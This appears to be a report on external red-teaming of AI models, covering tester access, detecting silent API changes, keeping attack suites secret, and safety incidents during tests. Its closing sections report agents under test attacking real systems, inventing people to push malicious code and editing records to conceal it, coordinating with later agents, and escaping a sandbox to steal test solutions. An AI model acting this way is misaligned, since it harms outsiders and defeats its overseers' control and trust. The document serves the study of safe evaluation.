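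Giving testers access also takes money and time. Company staff have to set up the systems and supervise the testers, and a long test may delay a launch. A large company can afford the staff, but it could lose a lead over a rival during the delay. The model may change so much during the test that the results no longer apply to the version customers get.

The risk of theft is a strong reason not to send copies of the weights to every qualified tester, but a much weaker reason to stop a few testers from reading the model's internal activity on the company's own servers.

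### Rooms, enclaves and tests by proxy

A company could let testers study a model's internal activity on site, in a guarded room, without taking anything away. Other industries already use such rooms to let visitors read confidential documents under escort, on computers without a wireless connection. This arrangement is slow and makes it hard for some testers to take part, especially those on other continents.

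A secure enclave, which is a sealed area of a processor, could replace the room. It can run the tester's attacks on the developer's model without either side reading the other's material. The enclave runs only software that both sides have approved and releases only the results they have agreed on. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues noted that enclaves still needed everyone online at the same time, and that privacy tools of this sort had to become more efficient to handle large computations.

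The developer can also run the test itself and have outsiders check its methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such a case. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a criminal could do with it. It judged that few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this, so it asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the training process in response to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions.

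That was better than no outside check, but the reviewers had to rely on what OpenAI showed them. A custodian also couldn't use this method for held-out attacks, because it would have to give the attacks to the developer.

Some security measures have the same drawback. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing testers' sessions, and having developers look for suspicious patterns in the queries. The developer can then train the model against any attacks in the logs. By contrast, the EU code bars companies from storing or analysing a tester's inputs and outputs without permission, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices. A compromise would be to log who connected, for how long and how much data they took out, but not the text of the session.

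Other recommendations from the taskforce are easier to accept. Login details would expire automatically, and testers would use hardware security keys and destroy confidential data afterwards. A custodian could put these terms into one standard contract, so that testers wouldn't have to negotiate them separately with each developer.

### What companies have granted

Companies have mostly given outside testers shallow access to their models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers of GPT-5 had used the ordinary API, a version with the filters off and a helpful-only version. The longest continuous access any tester had before release was between two and three weeks. That November, OpenAI wrote that several organisations could also read the model's reasoning.

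Google gave outside testers access to Gemini 2.5 Pro with its filters off for three to five weeks. xAI reported giving helpful-only or similar access to Grok-4 for more than five weeks, but didn't name its testers. The Future of Life Institute took much of this from the companies' own survey answers, and it recorded no outside testing for the models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Deeper access also limits what testers can publish, as METR's agreements with OpenAI showed. OpenAI's published contract excerpts treat the outputs of non-public models as confidential. A helpful-only version is never released to the public, so the tester may still need OpenAI's permission to publish results from it after the public model launches.

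Testers' access had not become much deeper by September 2026. METR got API access to Claude Mythos 5.1, with visible reasoning, for 10 business days, half the time that the EU code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. According to METR's account, which Anthropic published, the assessment relied mainly on information from the company: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR ran only a few tests of its own. That may have been enough for a preliminary view of how well the model could do AI research, but a red team couldn't judge the model's defences that way.

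UK AISI could read GPT-6 Astra's raw reasoning but didn't have time to finish testing whether monitors could follow Astra's work as an agent. It might have learned more from extra days of testing than from access to the model's internals, since internal data takes even longer to study.

### Permission to attack

An outsider with an ordinary account may have enough access to attack a model but lack permission to do so. AI companies' terms of service generally forbid customers to bypass safeguards, and abuse-detection software can't easily distinguish researchers from criminals. In the 2024 paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues warned that some researchers feared account suspensions or legal action. They asked companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who do safety research in good faith.

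A suspension can also ruin the measurements. If the company closes an account after 300 of 1,000 attacks, the success rate covers only the attacks the tester ran first. OpenAI has trained Astra to be more cautious with users whom its systems flag as high-risk. A tester whose early attacks set off the flag might spend the rest of the run testing a stricter model than most people use. That is partly realistic, because the flag would slow a criminal down too, but a criminal can try again from a new account.

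Companies have begun to make exceptions for people they have vetted. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives approved security researchers more permissive models. In September The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI also planned to give vetted security teams a version of Astra that refuses fewer legitimate defensive requests. Anthropic relaxes some of Mythos 5.1's biology safeguards for people in its Life Sciences Verification Program. These schemes are for people who want to use a model for security or biology, rather than people who want to attack the model itself and publish the results.

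The safe harbour in the RUSI framework is still only a recommendation. The framework, by Hurel and colleagues, lists it alongside liability waivers as a term that a developer and its chosen evaluator could put in a contract. This would help an auditor, but not a graduate student who finds a jailbreak without having a contract with the developer.

A custodian could extend the protection by registering independent researchers and getting each developer to agree in advance not to suspend or sue them for approved tests. Someone other than the developer would have to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Otherwise, the developer could withdraw protection from anyone whose results embarrassed it.

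### How far each candidate can get

Universities and nonprofits can use the public API of any model on sale, subject to its terms. They can also download open-weight models and study their internals, so they are well placed to develop white-box methods. For more than public access to a closed model, they need an invitation. FAR.AI got one for GPT-5, so AL1 is realistic for a nonprofit with a good reputation, but most university groups can't count on it.

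AI companies' red teams can get every level of access to their own models. For a rival's model, the most they can expect is something like the summer 2025 exchange, when OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some of their safeguards for each other.

Government institutes have had more access than most outsiders. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguards, details of how they worked and lists of known weaknesses, which amounts to parts of AL2. But a company can withhold this access, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos 5.1 out of UK AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The EU's AI Office can demand access by law, though it would need staff who could make use of a model's internal activity.

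Auditors who work in a company's offices have the best chance of seeing its documents, and of reaching AL3 if the company agrees, because nothing has to leave the building. In return, they will probably have to accept limits on what they publish.

A joint body doesn't need the same access for all its testers. It could ask every developer to give each approved tester AL1 access for 20 business days, and reserve access to the model's internal activity for one or two on-site auditors. These auditors could use published attacks freely, but they should run held-out attacks only on systems where the developer can't record them.

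## Repeating a test after the model behind the API has changed

However good a tester's access is, a score describes the model only on the day of the test. Suppose a custodian makes 200 "marigold" attacks on an AI assistant in March, and 24 of them (12%) succeed. In September it runs the suite again under the same model name, and 36 (18%) succeed. The developer may have changed the model or only its filters, the judge may have changed, or the rise may be due to chance. Until the custodian can tell these explanations apart, it can't say whether the assistant has become less safe.

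### What can change under one name

The most obvious change is to the weights, for instance when a developer trains a model further to resist a new jailbreak. The developer can also rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version of Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt three times in 2025. Its maker, xAI, blamed two incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Filters can change too, as can defaults such as the reasoning setting that led Gray Swan to mislabel some of its runs.

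A provider can also change how it runs a model. It may send requests to a smaller model at busy times, move to different chips, or save memory by storing the weights as less precise numbers (quantization). Some changes are accidental. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst point. If a tester had sent 200 attacks to Sonnet 4 then, about 32 would have been affected.

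A model's replies vary even when the model hasn't changed. Models normally pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Servers also process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the probabilities it gave for the next word fluctuated around a steady average. So a custodian who repeats a test can expect a success rate within the range that chance allows, but not identical replies.

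### Snapshots and retirement dates

Some API names refer to a snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version of a model, such as OpenAI's gpt-5-2025-08-07. Others always point to the newest version. Google switched gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before such a switch, but the name in a tester's records stays the same.

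A version number in the name doesn't solve the problem either. Google says its stable models "usually don't change". It released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a stable model on 13 August 2026. On 8 October it replaced the model with Gemini 3.8 Flash and began automatically sending requests for the old one to the new one. That is convenient for somebody running an app, but a tester who attacked "gemini-3.7-flash" in September and again in November would have tested two different models without getting an error message.

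Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that requests to a retired Claude model fail. For a tester, a failed request is much better than an answer from the wrong model. OpenAI and Google Cloud also publish rules on retiring models.

| Company | Notice before retirement | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants; previews may get as little as two weeks | The standard API refuses requests, but some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity |
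| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Requests fail, but Anthropic keeps the weights |
| Google | At least two weeks for previews; Google Cloud sets a stable model's date after its successor comes out | Google Cloud typically returns an error, while the Gemini API has redirected some requests to newer models |

The companies sometimes give less notice than this. In March 2026, Google shut down a preview of Gemini 3 Pro after 11 days' notice and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 14 October, OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Its rules allow a faster timeline for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI doesn't state in its schedule whether either applied.

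Model retirement dates limit how long anyone can check an old result. American and British government red teams hijacked the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 81% of attempts. Anthropic retired that version on 28 October 2025, so outsiders can't rerun the experiment. The two versions of AgentDojo, the test of agent hijacking, give different success rates for the standard attack on GPT-4o, 48% and 31%. The difference will be much harder to explain after OpenAI shuts down two dated snapshots of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027.

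### Whether 12% and 18% are really different

Chance is the easiest explanation to check. If the true success rate did not change, the best estimate of it is the average of the two runs, 15%. The gap between two runs of 200 attempts then has a standard error of √(0.15 × 0.85 × (1/200 + 1/200)), or about 3.6 percentage points. The observed gap of 6 points is about 1.7 standard errors.

Statisticians call this ratio z. By convention they want it above 1.96, which happens by chance only 5% of the time. If the assistant hadn't changed, a gap at least this large would still turn up about 9% of the time, so the custodian can't rule out chance.

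The custodian can't conclude that the assistant stayed the same either. If the true rates were 12% and 18%, a comparison with 200 attempts on each version would miss the difference about 60% of the time. The custodian would need about 550 attempts per version for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and about 2,000 per version if the rates were 12% and 15%.

These figures assume that every attempt is independent of the others. Suppose the 200 attempts come from 20 web pages, each with the planted instruction worded in ten ways. An assistant that follows the instruction in one wording will often follow it in the other nine, so the tenth attempt on a page adds little information. The usual correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings per page and ρ measures how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).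 With ρ at 0.3, the divisor is 3.7 and the 200 attempts are equivalent to about 54 independent ones. The custodian would do better to write more pages with fewer wordings of each instruction.

Running the same pages on both versions allows a page-by-page comparison, which recovers some of the lost precision. The comparison also shows where the 12 extra successes came from. If ten of them came from one page, the assistant has probably acquired one new weakness rather than become easier to fool in general.

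### When the scoring misleads

The best-known study of a changing model led to a dispute about scoring. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. In one early result, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying primes seemed to collapse. It correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March but only 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

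All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of that test, also tried 500 composite numbers. It found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", and concluded that neither could tell primes from composites.

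Chen and colleagues still found that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51% when they tested it on 500 primes and 500 composites. The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. The critics left out numbers with small factors, while Chen and colleagues included even numbers, which the March version could easily identify as composite.

The coding test is an even clearer warning that the scoring rule can change the result. Chen and colleagues first counted how often GPT-4's code ran exactly as the model had written it, and the share fell from 52% to 10% between the March and June versions. But the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which made it invalid. When the researchers removed this extra text from the same replies, 52% of the March answers and 70% of the June answers passed.

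In the study's security test, Chen and colleagues combined one widely shared jailbreak with 100 questions that a model should refuse, and people marked the answers by hand. GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 went only from 100% to 96%. GPT-4's drop is far too large to be chance, but every attempt used the same jailbreak. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 got better at resisting that jailbreak, perhaps because OpenAI had trained against it, and provides little evidence about other attacks.

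The critics mainly objected that people had confused capability with behaviour. A model gets most of its abilities from its long initial training, and later fine-tuning changes what it does with them. That is a good answer to the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable, but changes in behaviour still matter to a custodian because behaviour is what an attack suite measures. The study also compared two snapshots that OpenAI had labelled as different, so it isn't evidence of secret changes.

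The last-word rule for the "marigold" attack has the same flaw as the coding test. If a new version of the assistant adds a closing line to its replies, the measured success rate falls even though the assistant is just as vulnerable to the attack.

An AI judge can also change, especially if it runs behind an API itself. Suppose the assistant being tested stays the same, attacks on it succeed 10% of the time in both March and September, and the judge catches 90% of the successes. In March the judge also wrongly flags 3.3% of the failed attacks, so the measured success rate is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.033, or 12%. By September the judge has been updated and wrongly flags 10% of the failed attacks, which raises the measured rate to 18%.

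The best protection is a fixed judge, an AI model whose weights the custodian holds and runs with unchanging software. If the judge has changed anyway, the custodian can give March's stored replies to September's judge and see whether their score moves. It should also run the suite each time on an open-weight reference model that it keeps on its own machines. That model can't have changed, so a real shift in its score points to the testing equipment. With enough attempts to rule out luck, the possibilities look like this:

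| March replies, scored again | Reference model's score | Most likely reason for the assistant's rise to 18% |
|---|---|---|
| Still 12% | Steady | The assistant or its safeguards changed |
| Now 18% | Higher | The judge changed |
| Still 12% | Higher | The harness or the attacks changed |

A fixed judge can still misgrade replies in a new style, as the coding test did, so somebody has to read a sample of the September replies before concluding that the assistant is at fault.

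### Detecting a change from outside

The custodian can also test directly whether something behind the API has changed, without using up any attacks. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two sets of replies to the same prompts at the same temperature, one from the API and one from a reference, such as a copy of the model on the tester's own machine.

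The test compares two sets of replies by pairing replies to the same prompt and counting the positions at which they differ. If pairs from different sets differ more than pairs from the same set, the replies probably come from different models, or from one model that the provider has altered. To find out how big a gap chance could produce, the tester can shuffle all the replies into two new sets, measure the gap again, and repeat this many times.

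In simulations, about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts gave a median 77% chance of detecting changes such as quantization. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (each one model on one company's service) from nine companies that were offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave significantly different replies from those produced by the weights Meta had published. An endpoint could pass by matching the model at either of two common levels of precision, so none of the 11 failed just for using the cheaper one. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

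All of Perplexity's endpoints failed the test, and all of Together's passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together. Some endpoints differed more from the real Llama than an entirely different model would have. But the test doesn't show what a provider changed or whether the change made the model less safe. It had a 77% chance of detecting a change, so it may have missed some altered endpoints.

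Outsiders don't have the weights of closed models such as Claude, so they have to compare the API's current replies with its earlier ones. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues briefly trained a Llama model on computer code and could often detect the change in how it continued Wikipedia articles. This suggests that a custodian can watch for changes with harmless prompts and keep its secret attacks out of the developer's logs.

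Monitoring an API for model changes can be very cheap. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the log-probabilities for the next word. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs 14 cents a year per endpoint, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues. An earlier project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. In more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. A custodian that uses an open-weight model as its reference should therefore run the model itself rather than rent it from a hosting company.

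Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on the model marketplace OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. Their 2026 method detects model changes without them. It looks for prompts where two possible next words are almost tied, so that at the lowest temperature the model sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then picks the same word every time. The researchers found suitable prompts for most of the 131 endpoints they tested.

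Developers have been removing temperature, the setting this method needs. Google marked it as deprecated in July 2026. Anthropic removed it from the version of its API dated 21 October, and its newer models had already rejected any value but the default. This makes the newest closed models harder to monitor cheaply and stops testers from reducing the randomness in their own experiments.

A dishonest provider is harder to catch than a careless one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how providers could recognise test questions and use the real model only for those, or mix in replies from a cheaper model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, address the first tactic by using queries that don't form a recognisable pattern.

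*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for detecting a provider that answers only 10% of requests with a substitute model. The test had at least a 69% chance of detecting this in 13 of 16 set-ups, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 7% on all 26 honest endpoints. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined access bought from unofficial resellers and found that the models one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave significantly different replies from OpenAI's own service. A custodian can avoid most of these problems by testing closed models only through the developer's own API.

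### What to record for each run

A custodian that keeps only the success rate can't use most of these checks later. For each run, it should store the following:

- the model name it requested and the name the API returned, the platform, the API version and the time of every request
- the system prompt and settings, including reasoning, the safeguards in use and any special permissions on the account
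- the versions of the suite and harness, with a label that groups variants of the same attack
- every input and reply in full, including refusals and errors
- the judge's version and instructions, its verdicts, and the sample that people checked
- the reference model's score from the same week, and the replies to harmless monitoring prompts sent before, during and after the run.

The platform matters because companies can retire the same model on different dates on different platforms. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a post on Google's forum, a developer asked why one Google service listed an October 2026 date for the model and another listed none. The monitoring prompts sent during the run would help reveal a fault that started partway through, like the one Anthropic had in 2025.

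The custodian should keep these records in its own files. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down its Evals tools on 30 November and directed users to Promptfoo, so teams that had built their tests in Evals had to move them. The custodian also needs a copy of all the software it used, since updates to third-party software have broken tests in Inspect Evals.

### What to ask of developers, and who can insist

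Good records can show that an assistant changed, but usually only the developer knows how. A custodian could ask each developer for a dated log of changes to the weights, system prompt, filters and routing. A developer must be free to block a dangerous jailbreak within the hour, so it could log the fix afterwards. An entry such as "Cyber filter updated" would warn testers without helping attackers.

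Testers also need a frozen version of the model that stays available until they have finished the test and settled any dispute about it. This version should include the filters as well as the weights, because changing the filters can change the results. Keeping it running for a few approved testers would cost much less than keeping it running for the public.

Access to retired models is harder to get, but Anthropic has taken a first step by committing to preserve its models' weights for the long term. It acknowledges that retiring models deprives researchers of access for comparative studies, and it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. It retires models to free capacity for new ones, so it could reasonably refuse to run every old model all year, but bringing one back for approved testers for two weeks a year would cost far less.

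Until developers agree to this, a custodian should run both the old and new editions of the suite on a model during the notice period before its withdrawal. This connects the scores from the two editions. Sixty days is long enough if the staff and money are ready, but 11 days probably isn't.

Universities and nonprofits can ask for all this but have little power to get it. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about suspected changes in 2025, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. Researchers can still publish the changes they detect, which may embarrass a provider into explaining them.

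A company's own red team is by far the best placed to repeat a test, since it can rerun a retired model whenever the company will spare the hardware. Outsiders would have to take the result on trust. An auditor's contract can require advance notice of model changes and access to frozen versions, but a developer that dislikes those terms can look for an auditor that doesn't ask for them.

The European Commission can demand access to a model when it investigates a company, and any government that buys a lot of AI can require notice of model changes as a condition of purchase. UK AISI would have to rely on developers' goodwill.

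A joint body would have leverage if developers wanted its scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic already publish Gray Swan's results in their system cards. The body could put an expiry date on every score and mark a score as out of date if its monitoring detected an undeclared change to the model. A developer that wanted a current score would then have to declare its changes and provide a version for retesting. This would work best on companies that expect to score well. Making the others cooperate would take a government or a very large customer.

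## Public attacks, secret attacks and the safety of test runs

A developer that lends a custodian its model for retesting can also train the next version against every attack the custodian has published. Publication may also help criminals, who can copy the attacks that work. Keeping the attacks secret avoids both problems, but then outsiders can't check whether the tests were fair or the judge scored them correctly.

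The risk of publishing an attack depends on the attack. The "marigold" page is safe to show anyone, and a jailbreak for a model that its developer has retired is nearly harmless. But a universal jailbreak that gets a model on sale today to help with a biological weapon could do serious damage. If the jailbreak works on an open-weight model, the developer can't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

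Training against published attacks is legitimate. It makes the model resist those attacks, which is good for its users, and it helps small developers who would never be on a list of trusted recipients. But readers can no longer infer from the model's score on those attacks how it would cope with one it hasn't seen.

### Whether scores on published attacks carry over

Much of the direct evidence comes from guardrail models, small AI models that screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares their accuracy on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones. Every guardrail did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate on the published prompts, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. That 57-point drop is much larger than the difference of perhaps 8 points that chance would explain with 145 prompts.

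However, the new prompts were also harder. Most of the published ones were openly harmful, while the new ones had a harmful purpose hidden in an innocent-looking context. So the drop could come from memorising the published prompts, the difficulty of the new ones, or both.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even bigger drop. A detector called protectai-v2 got a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data, but caught none of the attacks in a set of 200 unfamiliar examples. Part of the drop may come from the change in task, because its makers built it to detect prompt injections and the 200 examples came from JailbreakBench's collection of requests.

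A determined attacker can cause a similar drop without any memorising. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examines published defences against attackers who adapt to each one, and concludes that attackers who know a defence can get past most existing guardrails. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on defending Google's models, accepts that conclusion.

Secret variants of the published attacks can show whether a developer has trained its model on the published ones, as long as the variants aren't harder to resist. Suppose 2% of the published attacks succeed against the model and 12% of the variants do. If the two sets succeed equally often against a reference model trained on neither, the developer has probably trained on the published set.

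### Gray Swan's 2025 competition with UK AISI

One of the best-documented private suites began as a public competition, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Contestants tried to make AI agents carry out 44 kinds of harmful behaviour. The agents ran on 22 models, whose names the organisers hid. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts, 62,000 of them successful, and paid $171,800 in prizes.

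The organisers turned the best 4,700 successful attacks, about one in 13, into a benchmark. They planned to keep its leaderboard private and update it through later competitions, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. The prizes came to less than $3 per successful attack and about $37 per attack in the benchmark. Even with the added costs of staff and computing, this is a cheap way to collect attacks.

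Competitions also produce attacks suited to current models. NIST explained that a fixed test can't imitate real attackers, who keep looking for new methods and tailor them to particular defences. In a later Gray Swan contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reported in March 2026 that some attacks had succeeded against every model.

Attacks from a competition are never completely secret, because their inventors know them. Testing a closed model can also leave each attack in the developer's logs, so a held-out set becomes less useful with use as well as with age.

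### Delayed release, vetted users, hashes and rotation

A custodian can delay publishing attacks rather than release them immediately or keep them secret. Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* sets out contest rules that required contestants to keep their submissions private until 30 days after the event. A month is long enough to add a filter to a hosted model but perhaps not to retrain it, and people running downloaded models may never install the fix.

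Another option is to give some people more access than others, as MLCommons did for the full version of its jailbreak test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) publishes the methods, the classification of attacks and the results. MLCommons withholds material that would help somebody carry out the attacks, but lets independent reviewers examine it under controlled access. Outsiders can therefore criticise the design, and a few of them can also check the details.

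Each additional reviewer increases the risk of a leak. If each of five organisations has a 1% chance of leaking the attacks in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 5%. With 50 organisations it is 39%. The custodian could trace a leak by giving each organisation slightly different wording, but by then the attacks would be out. A short list of reviewers is safer, though it will probably exclude some little-known person, such as a graduate student, who would have spotted a mistake.

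Hashes address a narrower worry, that the custodian might change its secret attacks after seeing the results. A hash is a short string computed from a file using a standard formula. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct a long, unpredictable file from its hash. The custodian publishes the hashes before the test and later shows the files to a reviewer, who recomputes the hashes and compares them with the published ones.

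If the custodian swaps 50 of 1,000 secret attacks after the test, a reviewer who asks to see 50 at random has about a 93% chance of catching at least one that doesn't match its hash. Somebody could work out the contents of a very short file, such as a single word, by hashing every word in the dictionary and looking for a match. Adding a long random string to each file before hashing it prevents this. But matching hashes can't show that the attacks were any good, that the custodian ran them all or that the judge was right.

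Every three months, the custodian could replace a quarter of its secret attacks and publish the retired ones with the models' replies. Outsiders could then look for bad prompts and scoring errors. The attacks that stayed secret would let the custodian compare new scores with old ones.

The difficulty is finding enough new attacks. Replacing a quarter of a suite of 1,800 attacks, about the size of Gray Swan's prompt-injection suite, would take 450 new ones every three months. At the 2025 competition's rate, prizes for those 450 would cost less than $20,000, but the custodian would also have to pay people to select and check the attacks. If a retired attack still works on models in use, publishing it could be dangerous, so the custodian should share it only with approved reviewers.

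### The Shadow Brokers theft

All these arrangements depend on somebody keeping the remaining attacks safe. The main warning about giving that job to a government is the leak of EternalBlue, a US National Security Agency (NSA) tool that used a flaw in Windows to break into computers over a network. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it, along with other NSA tools, and published it on 14 April 2017.

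Four weeks later, WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. The public still doesn't know how the Shadow Brokers got the tools.

The NSA failed to keep its hacking tool secret despite having far more money and experience in keeping secrets than any AI tester, so it would be unwise to assume that a custodian's security will hold. The NSA also reportedly knew about the Windows flaw for years before it warned Microsoft. Microsoft released a repair in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool, but many organisations hadn't installed it by May. An earlier warning would have given them more time to do so.

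A stolen jailbreak might do less damage than EternalBlue because a developer can change the filters on a hosted model for every customer at once, while Microsoft had to wait for each hospital to update its computers. But jailbreaks are harder to fix completely, as UK AISI's repeated successes against GPT-5.6 showed.

A custodian's best protection against theft is to give each dangerous attack promptly to the affected developers, because most of the attacks it holds will then no longer work on hosted models. It also needs an up-to-date list of its attacks and the models each one affects, so that it can warn every developer on the day it discovers a theft.

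### UK AISI's agents and the real world

In UK AISI's accident in July 2026, the danger came from the AI agents that the institute was testing, not from theft.

From 25 July, the institute compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. It ran seven models for a total of 122 attempts. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff gave the agents access to the live internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. They also switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to see what the models could do without them.

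In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledged that harm had sometimes been only narrowly avoided.

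The institute discovered the problem on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. It stopped the tests and isolated the machines within about an hour. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, and nobody had been watching the agents as they worked.

The figures imply that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went wrong, along with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These rates are unreliable because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The scores are unreliable too, because an agent that gets help from an earlier one may score higher than it would have alone.

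Bad test design was part of the cause. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't finish the task within the rules. But agents also misbehaved when the task was solvable. UK AISI hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The institute couldn't establish how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. That matters for judging the model's character, but the agents' actions affected a real maintainer either way.

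UK AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests and promised three changes before it resumed them.

1. Staff would have to justify giving an agent internet access, and would limit what it could reach.
2. Monitoring would run during the test and be able to flag or block an action as it happened.
3. Test designers would assume that an agent might exceed its instructions, limit the damage it could do, and check that it could solve the task in the intended way.

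Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, supported the second change, warning that detecting an incident afterwards "will not be enough" (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). The centre helped with the repairs. On 1 October the AI Security Institute reported that it had made all three changes and could resume "most evaluation activity". It described this as the first phase.

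The interruption lasted about two months. If only one institute had been able to run the world's dangerous tests, a model sold for as short a time as GPT-6 Astra could have gone without them for most of that time.

### OpenAI's statement and the tests at Irregular

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) published *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, which describes GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the UK AISI incident and a separate accident at the security company Irregular.

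Irregular had meant to run its hacking challenges offline and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the connection open. In one challenge, the invented target happened to have the same name as a real website, so the model broke into the real one. It then found login details and used them to operate the site. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, paused the tests and notified those affected.

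OpenAI promised to review its rules for outside testing. The review would cover how it identifies high-risk tests, when it allows internet access or weaker safeguards, how testers monitor a run, and what should make them stop. OpenAI also planned to bring together government institutes, evaluators and rival companies. That was a reasonable response, but it would give OpenAI more influence over tests of its own models. A custodian should let developers help set the safety rules without letting them choose the attacks.

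Anthropic had similar problems with Irregular's tests. It searched more than 141,000 past cybersecurity runs and found three incidents dating back to April (Moyo, 2026, *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests*). One Claude model got into a company's working database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*).

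Anthropic began looking for cases only after OpenAI disclosed an incident, so the earliest one went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic could search for them because it had the old transcripts. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) covers a fourth case, which Anthropic disclosed in September.

Meta also confirmed an incident in Irregular's tests. When a reporter asked whether other clients were affected, an Irregular spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and declined to "go into further details" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular may have owed its clients confidentiality, and it is preparing a paper on safer testing. UK AISI responded better, publishing a technical report and planning an outside review by METR. Such responses matter because people who can't inspect a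 secret test suite have to judge its custodian partly by how it handles failures.

The Hugging Face incident at OpenAI prompted Anthropic's search. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* describes a test environment whose only permitted connection let the models install software packages. The models found a way out and then broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the solutions to the test.

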